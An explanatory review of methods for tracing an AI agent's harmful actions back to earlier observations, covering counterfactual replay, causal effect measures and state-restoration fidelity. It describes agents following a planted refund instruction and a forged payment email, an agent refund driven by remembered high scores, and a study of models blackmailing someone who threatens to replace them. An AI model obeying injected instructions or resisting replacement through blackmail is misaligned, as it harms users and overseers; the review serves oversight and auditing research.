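# Tracing an AI agent's late actions to earlier observations in long trajectories

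## What does it mean to say that an earlier observation caused a later action?

An AI agent is a language model, a program trained to continue text, that works through a task by repeatedly acting and reading the result. It can search a mailbox, open a file, run a command or move money, and each result is added to the text from which the model generates its next step. A long run may include hundreds of these results. If the agent then does something harmful, the people who oversee it want to know which message, file or remembered note led to the action. Research on this problem is young and has no settled name for it. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it agentic attribution, while *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls it trajectory attribution. But "led to" can mean several things, and the different meanings identify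 different parts of the same run.

### The agent loop

In the notation of Qian and colleagues, the agent receives an observation o_t at step t, such as a tool result or a retrieved memory, and produces an action a_t:

a_t ~ π(· | H_t), where H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t)

H_t is the history, which is everything the agent has received and done so far. The policy π is the model together with its sampling settings. It assigns a probability to each possible next action given that history, and the agent samples its action from those probabilities. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) describes the same loop but writes the task separately from the record of actions and results. Actions include internal reasoning as well as tool calls. The trajectory is the complete ordered record, and a component is one unit of it, such as a message, a tool output or a reasoning step.

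Because the agent's actions are sampled randomly, the same history can lead to a bank transfer in one run and a question to the user in another. A cause in this setting therefore makes an action more likely but seldom guarantees it.

Researchers usually measure that chance as a log-probability. The model writes an action as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probability of the whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products are tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead, and log π(a | H) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens, each given the history and the tokens before it. If the sum falls by 0.69, the action has become half as likely. This number covers only one exact wording, and the same transfer with a different memo line is a different string. The chance that the agent sends the money at all includes every way of sending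 it, so in practice researchers estimate it by running the agent many times and counting how often it does.

Take an invented payments assistant whose run has eight components:

- c1: the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the agent
- c2: the user's request to pay a vendor's invoice
- c3: an email, apparently from the vendor, with forged bank details
- c4: the agent's plan to check the calendar, open the vendor file and pay
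- c5: a calendar output with no bearing on the payment
- c6: the vendor file, which repeats the forged details because the forger got at it too
- c7: the agent's reasoning that email and file agree, so the account must be right
- c8: the transfer to the forged account

The transfer, c8, is the target action, the one whose cause the overseer wants.

### Source, failed step and blame

Three questions about this transfer are easy to confuse: which observation led to it, which step made the task fail, and who is to blame.

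Most of the older work is about identifying the step where a run went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error for teams of cooperating agents. A mistaken action in a failed run is decisive if the run succeeds when that action is replaced with a correct one and the later actions are adjusted to match. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) still focuses on the earliest step whose error makes the task fail. In the payments run, that step is probably c4, because the money would have been safe if the agent had planned to telephone the vendor. The forged email cannot qualify, because only the agents' own actions are candidates. Zhang and colleagues' definition also assumes that everything goes right once the mistake is corrected,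 whereas a real agent might make another mistake at c7.

Searching for the failed step also works only if a step failed. Qian and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks an agent for news of a delayed parcel and gets a refund. No tool broke, and the customer may well be pleased. But the agent's memory held a record of earlier refunds that had earned high scores, and this overrode the customer's request. The refund loses the business money, but no error log will show it. In a run that they generated with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a family finance assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. Using their scoring method, they traced the advice to the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. This was one of only eight runs, seven of which they designed for the purpose, so it shows that such actions occur but not how often.

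Blame differs from causation because it depends on what a person knew or should have known. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman alone causes the prisoner's death, but each of the ten bears a degree of blame of 1/10. Blame for the transfer may fall on the forger, or on whoever let an agent send money without a phone call to the vendor, and no experiment on the agent can settle where it falls.

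This section is about the source of an action, but research on failed steps is also relevant because both kinds of study change part of a run and check whether what follows differs.

### Total effect and direct effect

The forged account number appears in both the email and the transfer, but this is weak evidence that the email caused the transfer, because the vendor file also contains the number. To establish that an observation caused an action, one has to intervene by changing the observation, keeping everything before it the same, and checking whether the probability of the action changes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies this idea to agents by changing one step of a recorded run and letting the same policy continue from there.

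What should happen to the components in between? Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes two answers. The total effect compares the chances of an outcome when an outside intervention sets the suspected cause to one value or another, and everything downstream responds as it will. The direct effect compares the same two values while all the intermediate variables stay fixed. For the email, with c3′ as its replacement:

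Total effect = P(c8 | c3) − P(c8 | c3′), with c4 to c7 produced afresh each time

Direct effect = π(c8 | c1, c2, c3, c4, …, c7) − π(c8 | c1, c2, c3′, c4, …, c7)

Some invented figures show how far apart the two can lie.

| Email (c3) | Components c4 to c7 | Chance of a transfer to the forged account |
|---|---|---|
| as recorded | produced afresh | 0.90 |
| genuine bank details | produced afresh | 0.30 |
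| deleted | produced afresh | 0.85 |
| as recorded | as recorded | 0.97 |
| genuine bank details | as recorded | 0.95 |

Replacing the email with genuine details gives a total effect of 0.60 and a direct effect of 0.02. The direct effect is small because c7 already contains the conclusion and the account number, so the agent hardly needs the email by the time it pays. Someone who looked only at the direct effect would wrongly conclude that the email didn't cause the payment.

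Whether to measure the direct or the total effect depends on the question. Pearl's example of a direct effect comes from discrimination law, where a court asks whether the employer would have acted the same way if the applicant had been of another race and everything else had been the same. A health authority that wants to know whether a drug helps patients needs the total effect, which includes the effect of any aspirin they take for headaches the drug causes. An overseer who asks whether the money would have been misdirected without the forged email also needs the total effect.

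Another problem with direct effects in agents is that the patched history can contradict itself. With genuine details in c3 and the old text in c7, the history says that the email and file agree when they do not. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, computes how unlikely such a patched history can be. In a toy model where a later step copies an earlier one 90% of the time, the policy would produce the combination that the direct effect depends on only 10% of the time.

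### Why the step just before the action is often the wrong answer

The same toy model shows that blaming the last step can mislead, because that step may make little difference to the outcome. A retrieval returns 0 or 1 at random, a tool call copies it with probability 0.9, and the outcome is the average of the two. Two other steps have no effect. Suppose the retrieval and the tool call are both 1. Redrawing the retrieval and letting the tool call follow lowers the expected outcome by 0.50. If the tool call is held at its recorded value, the drop is 0.25. Redrawing only the tool call lowers the expected outcome by just 0.05, because the call will usually copy the retrieval again.

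Shah makes the point with a support agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, makes up its mind to refund the customer, calls the refund tool and ends with a courteous message. To blame the call that issued the refund is, in Shah's words, "a category error", since the decision came one step earlier. (The planted instruction came earlier still.)

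One can defend choosing the later step if the question is where the outcome became inevitable, rather than what made the difference. Shah's rule picks the last point at which a fresh decision could still have rescued the run. When Mahale applied it to 60 simulated runs of the toy model, it picked the tool call every time, but the retrieval had the largest total effect in 52 of those runs, measured with the later steps' random draws held fixed. A report to an overseer has to state which of the two questions it answers.

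The best count for realistic runs comes from Chen and colleagues, who labelled one primary cause for each of more than 1,300 trajectories. They tested attribution methods on 531 unsafe actions. The labelled cause came immediately before the action in 189 of these and earlier in the other 342 (64%). On average, the cause was roughly three or four components before the unsafe action, and it was never more than 17 before. A language model helped produce the labels, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs could be explained in other ways. These results are enough to reject the rule "blame the last step", but we can learn little from them about causes hundreds of messages back.

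The agent's stated reason, c7 in the payments run, can also be mistaken for the cause because it reads like a confession. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such statements in a scenario where models blackmail someone who threatens to replace them. Sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on whether blackmail followed.

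### What takes the observation's place

In the table, the total effect of the email is 0.60 if genuine details replace the forged ones and 0.05 if the email is removed. Both figures are correct because they compare the forged email with different alternatives. If the email is removed, the agent still takes the forged account from the vendor file and pays. If the email contains genuine details, the agent finds that they disagree with the file and often stops to ask.

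So the question "did the email cause the transfer?" is incomplete until someone specifies what the email is being compared with. The most common choice is to compare it with no email, by deleting it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) connects deletion with what psychologists call a subtractive counterfactual, in which people judge an event's influence by imagining that it hadn't happened. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) notes that deleting words from a text often breaks its grammar and makes the model's output erratic, so it replaces them with neutral words that fit the sentence. Mahale doesn't delete steps at all, arguing that a run with a missing step is unlike anything the agent normally encounters. But using a neutral replacement answers a different question from deletion. For prediction models in general, *How do features act in an individual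 prediction?* (2026) explains that a replacement chosen without regard to its surroundings can create combinations that never occur, while one chosen to fit them changes the question.

The measured effect can depend heavily on the choice of replacement. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail into models' reasoning. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other models or other runs had effects close to zero. Sentences that the model itself produced when resampled at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. An agent writes its own reasoning but not its incoming email, so the nearest equivalent for c3 is an email that a real vendor could have sent. For an overseer who suspects forgery, the corrected version is usually the right comparison, because it changes the suspect content but is still an ordinary email.

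The action must be specified just as carefully, because different parts of it can depend on different observations. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) discusses an airline agent that cancels a reservation. The decision to cancel depends on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's original request. In the payments run, c2 explains why the agent paid anyone at all, but we have to look at c3 and c6 to explain why it paid this account.

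### Necessary and sufficient causes

An email can matter because the transfer would not have happened without it, or because it was enough to bring the transfer about. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give each idea a definition. The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would have failed to occur without the cause, given that both in fact occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred. Write p for the chance of the outcome with the cause and q for the chance without it. Then, under two assumptions:

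Necessity = (p − q) / p

Sufficiency = (p − q) / (1 − q)

The first assumption is that no hidden factor influences both the cause and the outcome. An overseer ensures this by setting the observation themselves. The second assumption is that the cause never prevents the outcome. If the second assumption fails, the formulas still give lower bounds.

The forged email has a necessity of 0.67 and a sufficiency of 0.86 when compared with a genuine email (p = 0.90, q = 0.30). When compared with no email (q = 0.85), its necessity drops to 0.06 and its sufficiency to 0.33. The 0.86 also depends on the forged vendor file, which was present in every run. If the file had been genuine, the forged email might have made the agent suspicious instead.

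Redundancy of this kind is a standard problem for tests of necessity. Halpern gives the example of a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started, so the forest would still burn if one were removed. To handle such cases, Halpern assigns each cause a degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. A voter in an 11–0 election gets 1/6. If the email and the vendor file were each enough to cause the transfer, each would get 1/2, even though removing either one alone would not prevent it.

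Redundancy is common in language models' reasoning because they repeat themselves. In the tests reported in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), deleting or altering a single reasoning step had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases, apparently because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. Macar and colleagues found that removed content often resurfaces later in the reasoning, so they had to remove it repeatedly to measure its effect. An overseer who changes one component at a time can therefore miss both causes of an action when either was enough to produce it. Changing components in pairs would reveal the effect of the email and the vendor file, but it requires many more tests. The seven candidates in the payments run make 21 pairs, and a history of 300 components makes 44,850.

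## What does rerunning the agent from an earlier point show?

The probabilities in the payments example are invented. To get real ones, an overseer has to put the agent back where it was before the suspect component arrived and let it run again, many times. For the forged email, c3, the experiment has five steps:

1. Restore the state just before c3 arrived, including the agent's history (c1 and c2), the files and the bank accounts.
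2. Replace the forged email with a genuine one.
3. Let the same agent, with the same sampling settings, continue from there K times.
4. Restore the state again, leave the forged email in place, and let the agent continue another K times.
5. Count the transfers to the forged account in each group and subtract one share from the other.

The placebo replay in step 4 is needed because the original run shows only one of the many ways the agent could have responded to the forged email. *ReplayRCA* (2026) subtracts placebo replays from its scores because an agent may recover by chance and because restarting it may itself have an effect. The procedure also depends on restoring the earlier state correctly, which is difficult.

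Everything after the email can change, so the experiment measures the email's total effect. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses a shorter version. It keeps the run fixed up to one decision, edits what the model sees there, and compares samples of the next action only, on the grounds that full reruns drift apart for unrelated reasons. An overseer who did this at the transfer, with c4 to c7 as recorded, would measure the direct effect (0.02 in the invented figures), and the email would appear not to have caused the transfer. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) uses the longer version for search agents, replacing the evidence from one search and then resuming the live agent. An edited transcript cannot show whether the agent would have noticed the fault and recovered.

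### Why the result is a range

Suppose K is 20, and the agent pays the forged account in 18 of the 20 placebo replays and in 6 of the 20 replays with a genuine email. The estimated effect is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, but another 40 replays would give somewhat different counts. A confidence interval gives the range of underlying probabilities that fit the count reasonably well. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives 95% intervals of 0.70 to 0.97 for the placebo replays and 0.15 to 0.52 for the replays with a genuine email. The intervals don't overlap, so the email almost certainly made a difference, but the size of the effect is still rather uncertain.

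One replay of each kind would show very little. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which describes a training method for coding agents, gives an example in which an agent fixing a numerical bug read the test file at turn 3 and later succeeded. In a sampled alternative, it read the documentation instead and failed. The method subtracts the second outcome from the first, giving turn 3 a credit of 1 − 0 = 1, but the paper warns that a single pair like this does not establish what the action contributed.

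In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) avoided the problem by setting the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to zero. Their agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 1,000 questions by searching Wikipedia. They deleted each passage it had read, one at a time, kept the earlier history and let the agent continue. They checked whether the final answer got worse, the next search found less useful evidence, or the agent needed more turns.

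Experiments on observations in real runs are rare in this literature, and this one covered 23,322 observations. In 35.7% of cases, deleting the passage hurt the run on balance, even though the passage didn't help a model that saw only it and the question. For example, one question asked for the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage naming Linda Lingle didn't mention a party, but without it the agent would not have known whose party to look up. An overseer who skims a run for suspicious-looking content could therefore easily miss the observation that mattered.

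The 35.7% figure probably somewhat overstates how often the deleted passage was a cause. Any net worsening counted, however slight, and each comparison used one original run and one rerun. As Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge, a language model is not perfectly deterministic even at a temperature of zero, so the deletion may not have caused some of the differences.

### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, treats the agent's randomness as part of the result and reports an interval for every effect. It offers five interventions.

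| Intervention | What changes at step k | Example from the payments run |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The agent draws its action again from the same history | The agent writes its plan, c4, afresh |
| Action | The overseer forces a particular action | The agent telephones the vendor |
| Observation | The overseer replaces a tool result | A genuine email arrives instead of the forged one |
| Context | The overseer edits the history the agent sees | The email disappears from the history just before c8 |
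| Policy | Another model takes over from this step | A different model handles everything after c6 |

To find the responsible step, the tool applies the resample intervention at every step. For each step k, it keeps the earlier actions as recorded, redraws the action at k, and lets the agent continue from there K times. It then compares the share of bad outcomes with the outcome of the recorded run.

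The drawback, as Shah points out, is that redrawing an early step also redraws every later one. Suppose an agent checks a calendar, decides whether to pay, and then pays. Only the decision matters, and it goes wrong 40% of the time. It went wrong in the recorded run, so the bad outcome counts as 1. If the agent redoes the decision, the chance of a bad outcome falls to 0.4. Redoing the calendar check also lowers it to 0.4, because the agent then has to decide again. The irrelevant check and the crucial decision therefore have the same effect, 0.6. Redoing only the payment changes nothing, since the bad decision stands.

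Shah's solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which Mahale tested. It selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which in this example is the decision.

### Does the rule find the observation?

The resample intervention alone cannot identify the email as the cause, because it redraws the agent's actions and leaves the email unchanged. For Shah's refund agent, the tool's report lists the decision to refund as the cause and shows the planted instruction among the things the agent had read by then. A person reading the report will surely blame the instruction, and will probably be right, but the resampling has not tested it. Testing it requires using the observation intervention to replace the message.

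The rule works less well when an observation reliably causes harm. In the invented payments figures, the agent sends the money to the forged account 90% of the time if it redoes everything after the email, and 97% of the time if it redoes only the transfer. Twenty reruns per step would usually be too few to distinguish either figure from the recorded run. If redoing c7 made as little difference, the rule would identify no cause, although a genuine email would have cut the chance of the transfer by 0.60.

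More reruns make the answer worse, even though the agent stays the same. With 1,000 reruns, about 970 would end in the transfer, which is enough to tell 0.97 from 1. The latest step with a detectable effect would then be c8, the transfer itself, but the rule is meant to prevent blaming the step that carries out the harm.

The rule still helps narrow the search. If it places the commitment at c7, anything that arrived after c7 cannot have led to it, so the overseer can use the remaining reruns to replace the observations before c7.

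### Causes that only work together

Shah tested the tool on two synthetic models, small simulations with causes planted in known places. In one, the middle of three steps decides the outcome. The rule picked that step, and redrawing the step after it had no significant effect.

In the other model, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. Shah gives the total effect as 1 − q², or 0.91, which fits a chance of q = 0.3 that a redrawn step goes wrong. The total effect is the difference between the chance of a bad outcome when both steps stay as recorded, which is 1, and the chance when both are redrawn, which is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

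The total effect of 0.91 has to be divided between the two steps. If one step stays bad, redrawing the other lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 1 to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. Counting 0.70 for each step gives 1.40, which is more than the total. If one step is redrawn, fixing the other as bad raises the chance only from 0.09 to 0.30, an effect of 0.21. The Shapley value averages a step's contribution over all the orders in which the steps could be fixed. Here that is the average of 0.70 and 0.21, or 0.455 for each step. Shah's estimates from repeated sampling were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant one. They summed to 0.909, close to the exact total of 0.91.

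The point-of-commitment rule would identify only the second of these two steps, although both are equally responsible. An overseer who suspects that two inputs jointly caused an action therefore needs something like the Shapley calculation.

These tests show only that the arithmetic works when the causes are known and the simulation is tiny, so they are not evidence that the tool finds the right cause in real runs of language-model agents. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) notes that the two synthetic models are the tool's only validation. The refund run is a demonstration with mock tools.

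### Finding a cause by repairing the run

Other methods replace a step with a better one and check whether the run now succeeds. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) does this for single agents. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does it for teams in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs the others. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of the repair to revise the original diagnosis, and *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses repairs to label training data.

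| Method | What changes | What runs again | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalFlow | A reasoning step or tool call, with three proposed corrections | The later steps, or a model predicts the result | Any one correction turns failure into success |
| DoVer | The orchestrator's plan or one of its messages | The team, from that point, three times | At least two of the three runs succeed |
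| REFLECT | A repair message joins the recorded conversation | The agent, from that point | The outcome flips |
| AgenTracer | Each action in turn, starting with the first | Every later step | The first correction to flip the outcome marks the decisive step |

All four start from a failed task and change either the agents' own work or the instructions the agents receive while doing it. In the payments run, they could show that a phone call to the vendor would have prevented the loss, but none would replace the forged email with a genuine one.

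CausalFlow uses the most lenient criterion. It gives a step a responsibility score of 1 if any of three corrections to that step leads to success, and 0 otherwise, so one success counts as much as three. If the agent had a 30% chance of recovering from that point regardless of the correction, and the reruns were independent, at least one of the three would succeed 66% of the time.

Corrections can also succeed because the model that writes them sees the correct answer to the task, though it is told not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues withheld the answer, the share of successful corrections fell from 63% to 41% on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult web-search questions, and from 65% to 59% on medical browsing questions. It hardly changed on school mathematics and rose on programming tasks. At least for web search, then, some of the successes came from the answer rather than from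 fixing the step.

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), with rates from 21.9% on SealQA Hard to 52.4% on school mathematics. According to the paper's main description, only the programming repairs, 201 of the total, were checked by running the result. For the rest, a language model predicted or graded the outcome. In a manual check of 30 repairs from each of the two browsing benchmarks, about nine in ten of those with a clear verdict were sound, so the repairs themselves are mostly believable.

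A successful repair may not identify the cause of a failure. In a follow-up test on 100 failed mathematics runs, the researchers tried five corrections at each of 825 steps, and at 615 steps two or more of the five succeeded. That is about six steps per run, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that failures usually come down to one to three steps. A score that so many steps can receive does little to single out one of them. A repair can also succeed without any diagnosis. Self-Refine, a simpler method that has the model criticise and rewrite its whole answer, repaired 80.3% of the failed programming tasks, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow.

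DoVer is stricter and accounts for the possibility that an edit fails for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. A language model first reads the log and proposes what went wrong. The system then edits the plan or message, reruns the team of agents three times and checks whether they carried out the new instruction. In one case, the instruction was to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the browsing agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single screen. The run failed again, but because the agent hadn't carried out the instruction, the failure didn't show whether the diagnosis was right.

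Such cases were common. On two sets of harder tasks, 58% and 67% of the tests were inconclusive. On an easier set from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, 29% were inconclusive, while 35% of diagnoses were confirmed and 24% refuted. The edited runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on the harder sets, 27.5% on the easier one and 49.0% on mathematics problems. DoVer's criterion does not compare edited runs with unedited reruns, so an unknown share of these successes may be chance recovery.

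Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same failure. Their agents often tried one plan, gave up and tried another, making a separate mistake in each attempt. In a run like that, there may be no single step that caused the failure. The same is probably true of harmful actions, since a bank transfer, for example, can usually be stopped at more than one step.

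REFLECT checks the repair a little more thoroughly. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it reruns the agent at temperature zero after adding the repair message, and it includes placebo and wrong-step controls. The wrong-step control is useful because a helpful hint might make the run succeed wherever it appears. Lin and colleagues report that on all four of their benchmarks, REFLECT located errors more accurately than other methods using the same auditing model, with the largest gains on structured tool use.

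AgenTracer applies the previous section's definition of a decisive error. An analyser model that knows the correct solution corrects the first action, simulates the rest of the run and checks the outcome. If the run still fails, the analyser moves on to the second action, and so on until a correction works. This search is biased towards early steps. If each rerun has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck and the first ten steps are all irrelevant, there is a 65% chance that the search wrongly labels one of them the decisive error. Placebo replays at each step would expose the problem.

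The researchers also corrupted single actions in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. They collected more than 2,000 labelled runs in total, which they used to train an 8-billion-parameter model to find the decisive step by reading a transcript. Without access to the correct answer, the trained model named the right step in 20.7% of hand-built cases and 37.3% of automatically generated ones on Who&When, a benchmark with human labels. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger general model from 2025, scored 19.0% and 38.8%. After training on the replay labels, the small model did about as well as the larger one, but both were wrong in most cases.

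### When the action was improbable to begin with

Now suppose a more careful payments assistant pays the forged account in only 2% of runs after reading the forged email, and in 0.1% of runs after reading a genuine one. It has made one of these transfers, and the overseer wants to know why.

Twenty placebo replays would probably not reproduce it. The chance of seeing no forged transfer at all is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 67%. Replays with the genuine email would almost certainly show none either. The measured effect would then be zero, but this would be a failure to detect the email's influence and not evidence against it. (Zero out of 20 is compatible with a true chance as high as 16%.)

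Comparing the replays with the recorded run, as Shah's resampling does, creates the opposite error here. The recorded run counts as 1 because the transfer happened. If the overseer changes the calendar output, c5, which has no bearing on the payment, about 2% of the reruns end in the transfer, so the calendar appears to have an effect of 0.98. Nearly any other change early in the run would appear to have the same effect. A placebo replay avoids this error because it leaves the calendar as it was, and the transfer is just as rare. Shah's resample intervention can supply this control if the overseer applies it right after the unaltered observation.

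With enough reruns, the overseer can still conclude that the transfer would very probably not have happened without the forged email, even though the email rarely produces one. The email's total effect is only 0.019, but it makes the transfer 20 times as likely. Using the formulas from the previous section, its probability of necessity is (0.02 − 0.001) / 0.02 = 0.95, while its probability of sufficiency is about 0.02. Estimating these values takes many reruns, since even 500 placebo replays would yield only about ten transfers.

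Finding out where the run became unusual takes less compute. The overseer restores the run at later and later points, changes nothing, and counts how often the transfer follows. If it follows in 2% of reruns from just after the vendor file (c6) and 97% from just after the agent's reasoning (c7), then the rare event was the agent writing that reasoning. Looking for the point of commitment works well in this case. Nothing in the history can fully explain why the agent wrote c7 this time, because the same history usually leads it to write something else. But the overseer can test whether the forged email made c7 more likely. If the model's probabilities are available, the overseer can compare the log-probability of c7 under the forged and the genuine email, without waiting for the agent to write it again.

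## Can the earlier state be restored faithfully enough?

A replay can mislead if the agent does not really restart from where it was. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish three things that have to match the original run at that point:

- the agent's history
- the environment, such as files, databases, mailboxes and bank accounts
- the process state, which is whatever the running programs hold in memory, including open files and the positions of their random-number generators

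The history is easy to copy because it is only text. The environment is harder to restore. If a coding agent deletes a file, removing the command from the history does not bring the file back. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* that files and memory must be restored together, because if only the files are restored, a running program's memory still holds contents that no longer exist on disk. Their sandbox, an isolated computer for the agent to work in, saves both in about 11 milliseconds and usually restores them in about 2, which makes frequent snapshots practical.

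Instead of loading a snapshot, an overseer can re-execute the recorded actions from the beginning. *ReplayRCA* does this, and checks that every observation matches the recorded one byte for byte before changing anything. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, rebuilt 708 states for coding agents by re-executing 11,702 recorded steps. The codes that report whether a command succeeded matched the original ones 99.99% of the time. That is a good result for self-contained coding tasks, but a payments agent also depends on a bank and a mail server, which an overseer cannot reset.

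### Why replays drift

Hosted models' outputs vary even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always choose its most likely next token. Computers round after each step of arithmetic, and the way a server groups incoming requests changes the order of the steps. The resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model chooses.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. With one model, two runs of the same task typically first differed at token 5 at the usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero. In one pair at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens of the model's output were identical. The agent then proposed searching for a piece of code in one run and checking the source in the other. It looked in a single file in the first run and failed the task, but looked through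 a whole directory in the second and succeeded.

The amount of variation depends on the server. Gonuguntla restarted two models at temperature zero with nothing changed. The smaller model departed from its recorded actions in more than 90% of cases, and the larger one, which used a different compressed number format, did so in about half. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a hosted model at a temperature of 1.0, and none of the four comparable pairs of answers matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched.

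The server's variation harms a replay experiment less than one might expect, because it adds to the randomness that repeated continuations already measure. It matters most when the model's choice is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that a token's probability shifts noticeably between identical runs if it lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1.

Tools are a more serious problem. Twenty replays of the payments run could send the money another eighteen times. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope, and *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) advises running them in a sandbox. Outside services can also respond differently during a replay. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Wikipedia's server refused a replayed request it had answered in the original run, because it had received too many requests. An overseer can supply the recorded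 responses instead, but only while the agent makes the same requests as in the original run, and an agent given a genuine email may make new ones.

Luan and colleagues also measured how often a failure recurs when nothing is changed. They took 536 failed runs by teams of agents, reproduced the recorded steps exactly up to the failure, and let the teams continue at temperature zero. The same failure recurred in 80.8% of replays, compared with 68.0% when the teams restarted the whole task. The difference grew from about 10 percentage points with two or three reused steps to 26 with nine or more. A language model judged whether the failure was the same, and a manual check suggested that the model was wrong in at most about 7% of cases. The replays in which the failure did not recur don't necessarily indicate faulty restoration, since some of the original failures may have been partly due to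 chance.

Sometimes the original model is no longer available. OpenAI stops accepting standard requests to a model after its shutdown date, which is December 11, 2026 for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, according to a schedule quoted in the forum thread *Clarification needed*. Requests to retired Anthropic models also fail (*Model deprecations*). Anthropic has committed to preserving the models' weights (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*), so it could in principle still run such a replay, but an outside overseer could not.

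A newer model is a poor substitute for the original one. When Gonuguntla handed a run to a different model early on, about three quarters of the continuations departed from the record at the next action, compared with 6% to 35% when the same model continued. Replaying the forged email with a newer model would therefore mostly show how that model responds to forged emails.

### Identical snapshots, different continuations

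Pakhomov and Nijkamp's main experiment, published in November 2026, left out the model so that only the restoration could cause a difference. They took 24 states from AgentCE-Bench, a set of simulated tasks, and made its tools fail at random 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed script with access to the right answers continued from each state and retried whenever a tool failed.

Five copies restored from each snapshot had identical hashes (short fingerprints computed from the saved data) and behaved identically in all 24 states. But they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one.

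The cause was the random-number generator that determined when a tool would fail. Such a generator produces a fixed list of numbers from a starting value, the seed. The live run was already partway down the list, but every restored copy started again at the top. The copies agreed with one another because they all had this fault, and the fault did not show up in the hash because the snapshot did not include the generator's position. The restored copies were hardly better than copies with unrelated tool failures, which would have produced differences in about 11 and 20 states.

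Saving and restoring the generator's position removed every difference. Rebuilding the state by re-executing the recorded steps also worked, because those steps advance the generator.

The final grade did not differ in any state, because the script kept trying until it succeeded. An overseer who compared only outcomes would have concluded that the restoration was perfect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such a fault changes what a model-driven agent does, but such agents can behave differently and still get the same grade. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), clinical agents repeated each task five times. In 38 of these five-run groups, the agents' medical orders differed but the pass-or-fail verdict did not, and in 36 of those 38 groups all five runs failed.

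The fault also affects how many independent replays an overseer has. If 20 copies all start from the same place in the list, they draw the same sequence of tool failures, so they are not 20 independent tests. The overseer needs to give each continuation fresh random numbers to estimate how often the transfer follows the forged email, but has to restore the original position in the list to find out what would have happened in this particular run.

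### The AppWorld census

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) looked for such faults in recorded agent runs on AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps, including a phone, email and a music service, which agents operate by writing code. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 by an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They re-executed each run's recorded code twice under each of two settings, making 284 replays, without calling the model again.

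One setting used the recorded configuration, and the other also reset the random-number generator before every interaction. The number of runs that counted as faithfully replayed depended on what had to match:

| What had to match the original | Recorded configuration | Generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
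| Test results only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The gap between the settings is 26 runs under the strictest check but only 4 under the next. In most of the 26, the printed output differed only in the text of login tokens, the temporary passes that an app issues after a login. The other four had real differences in the phone's database, including its password-reset codes, although the test results matched. (One run never finished within the time limit, so its final state is unknown.)

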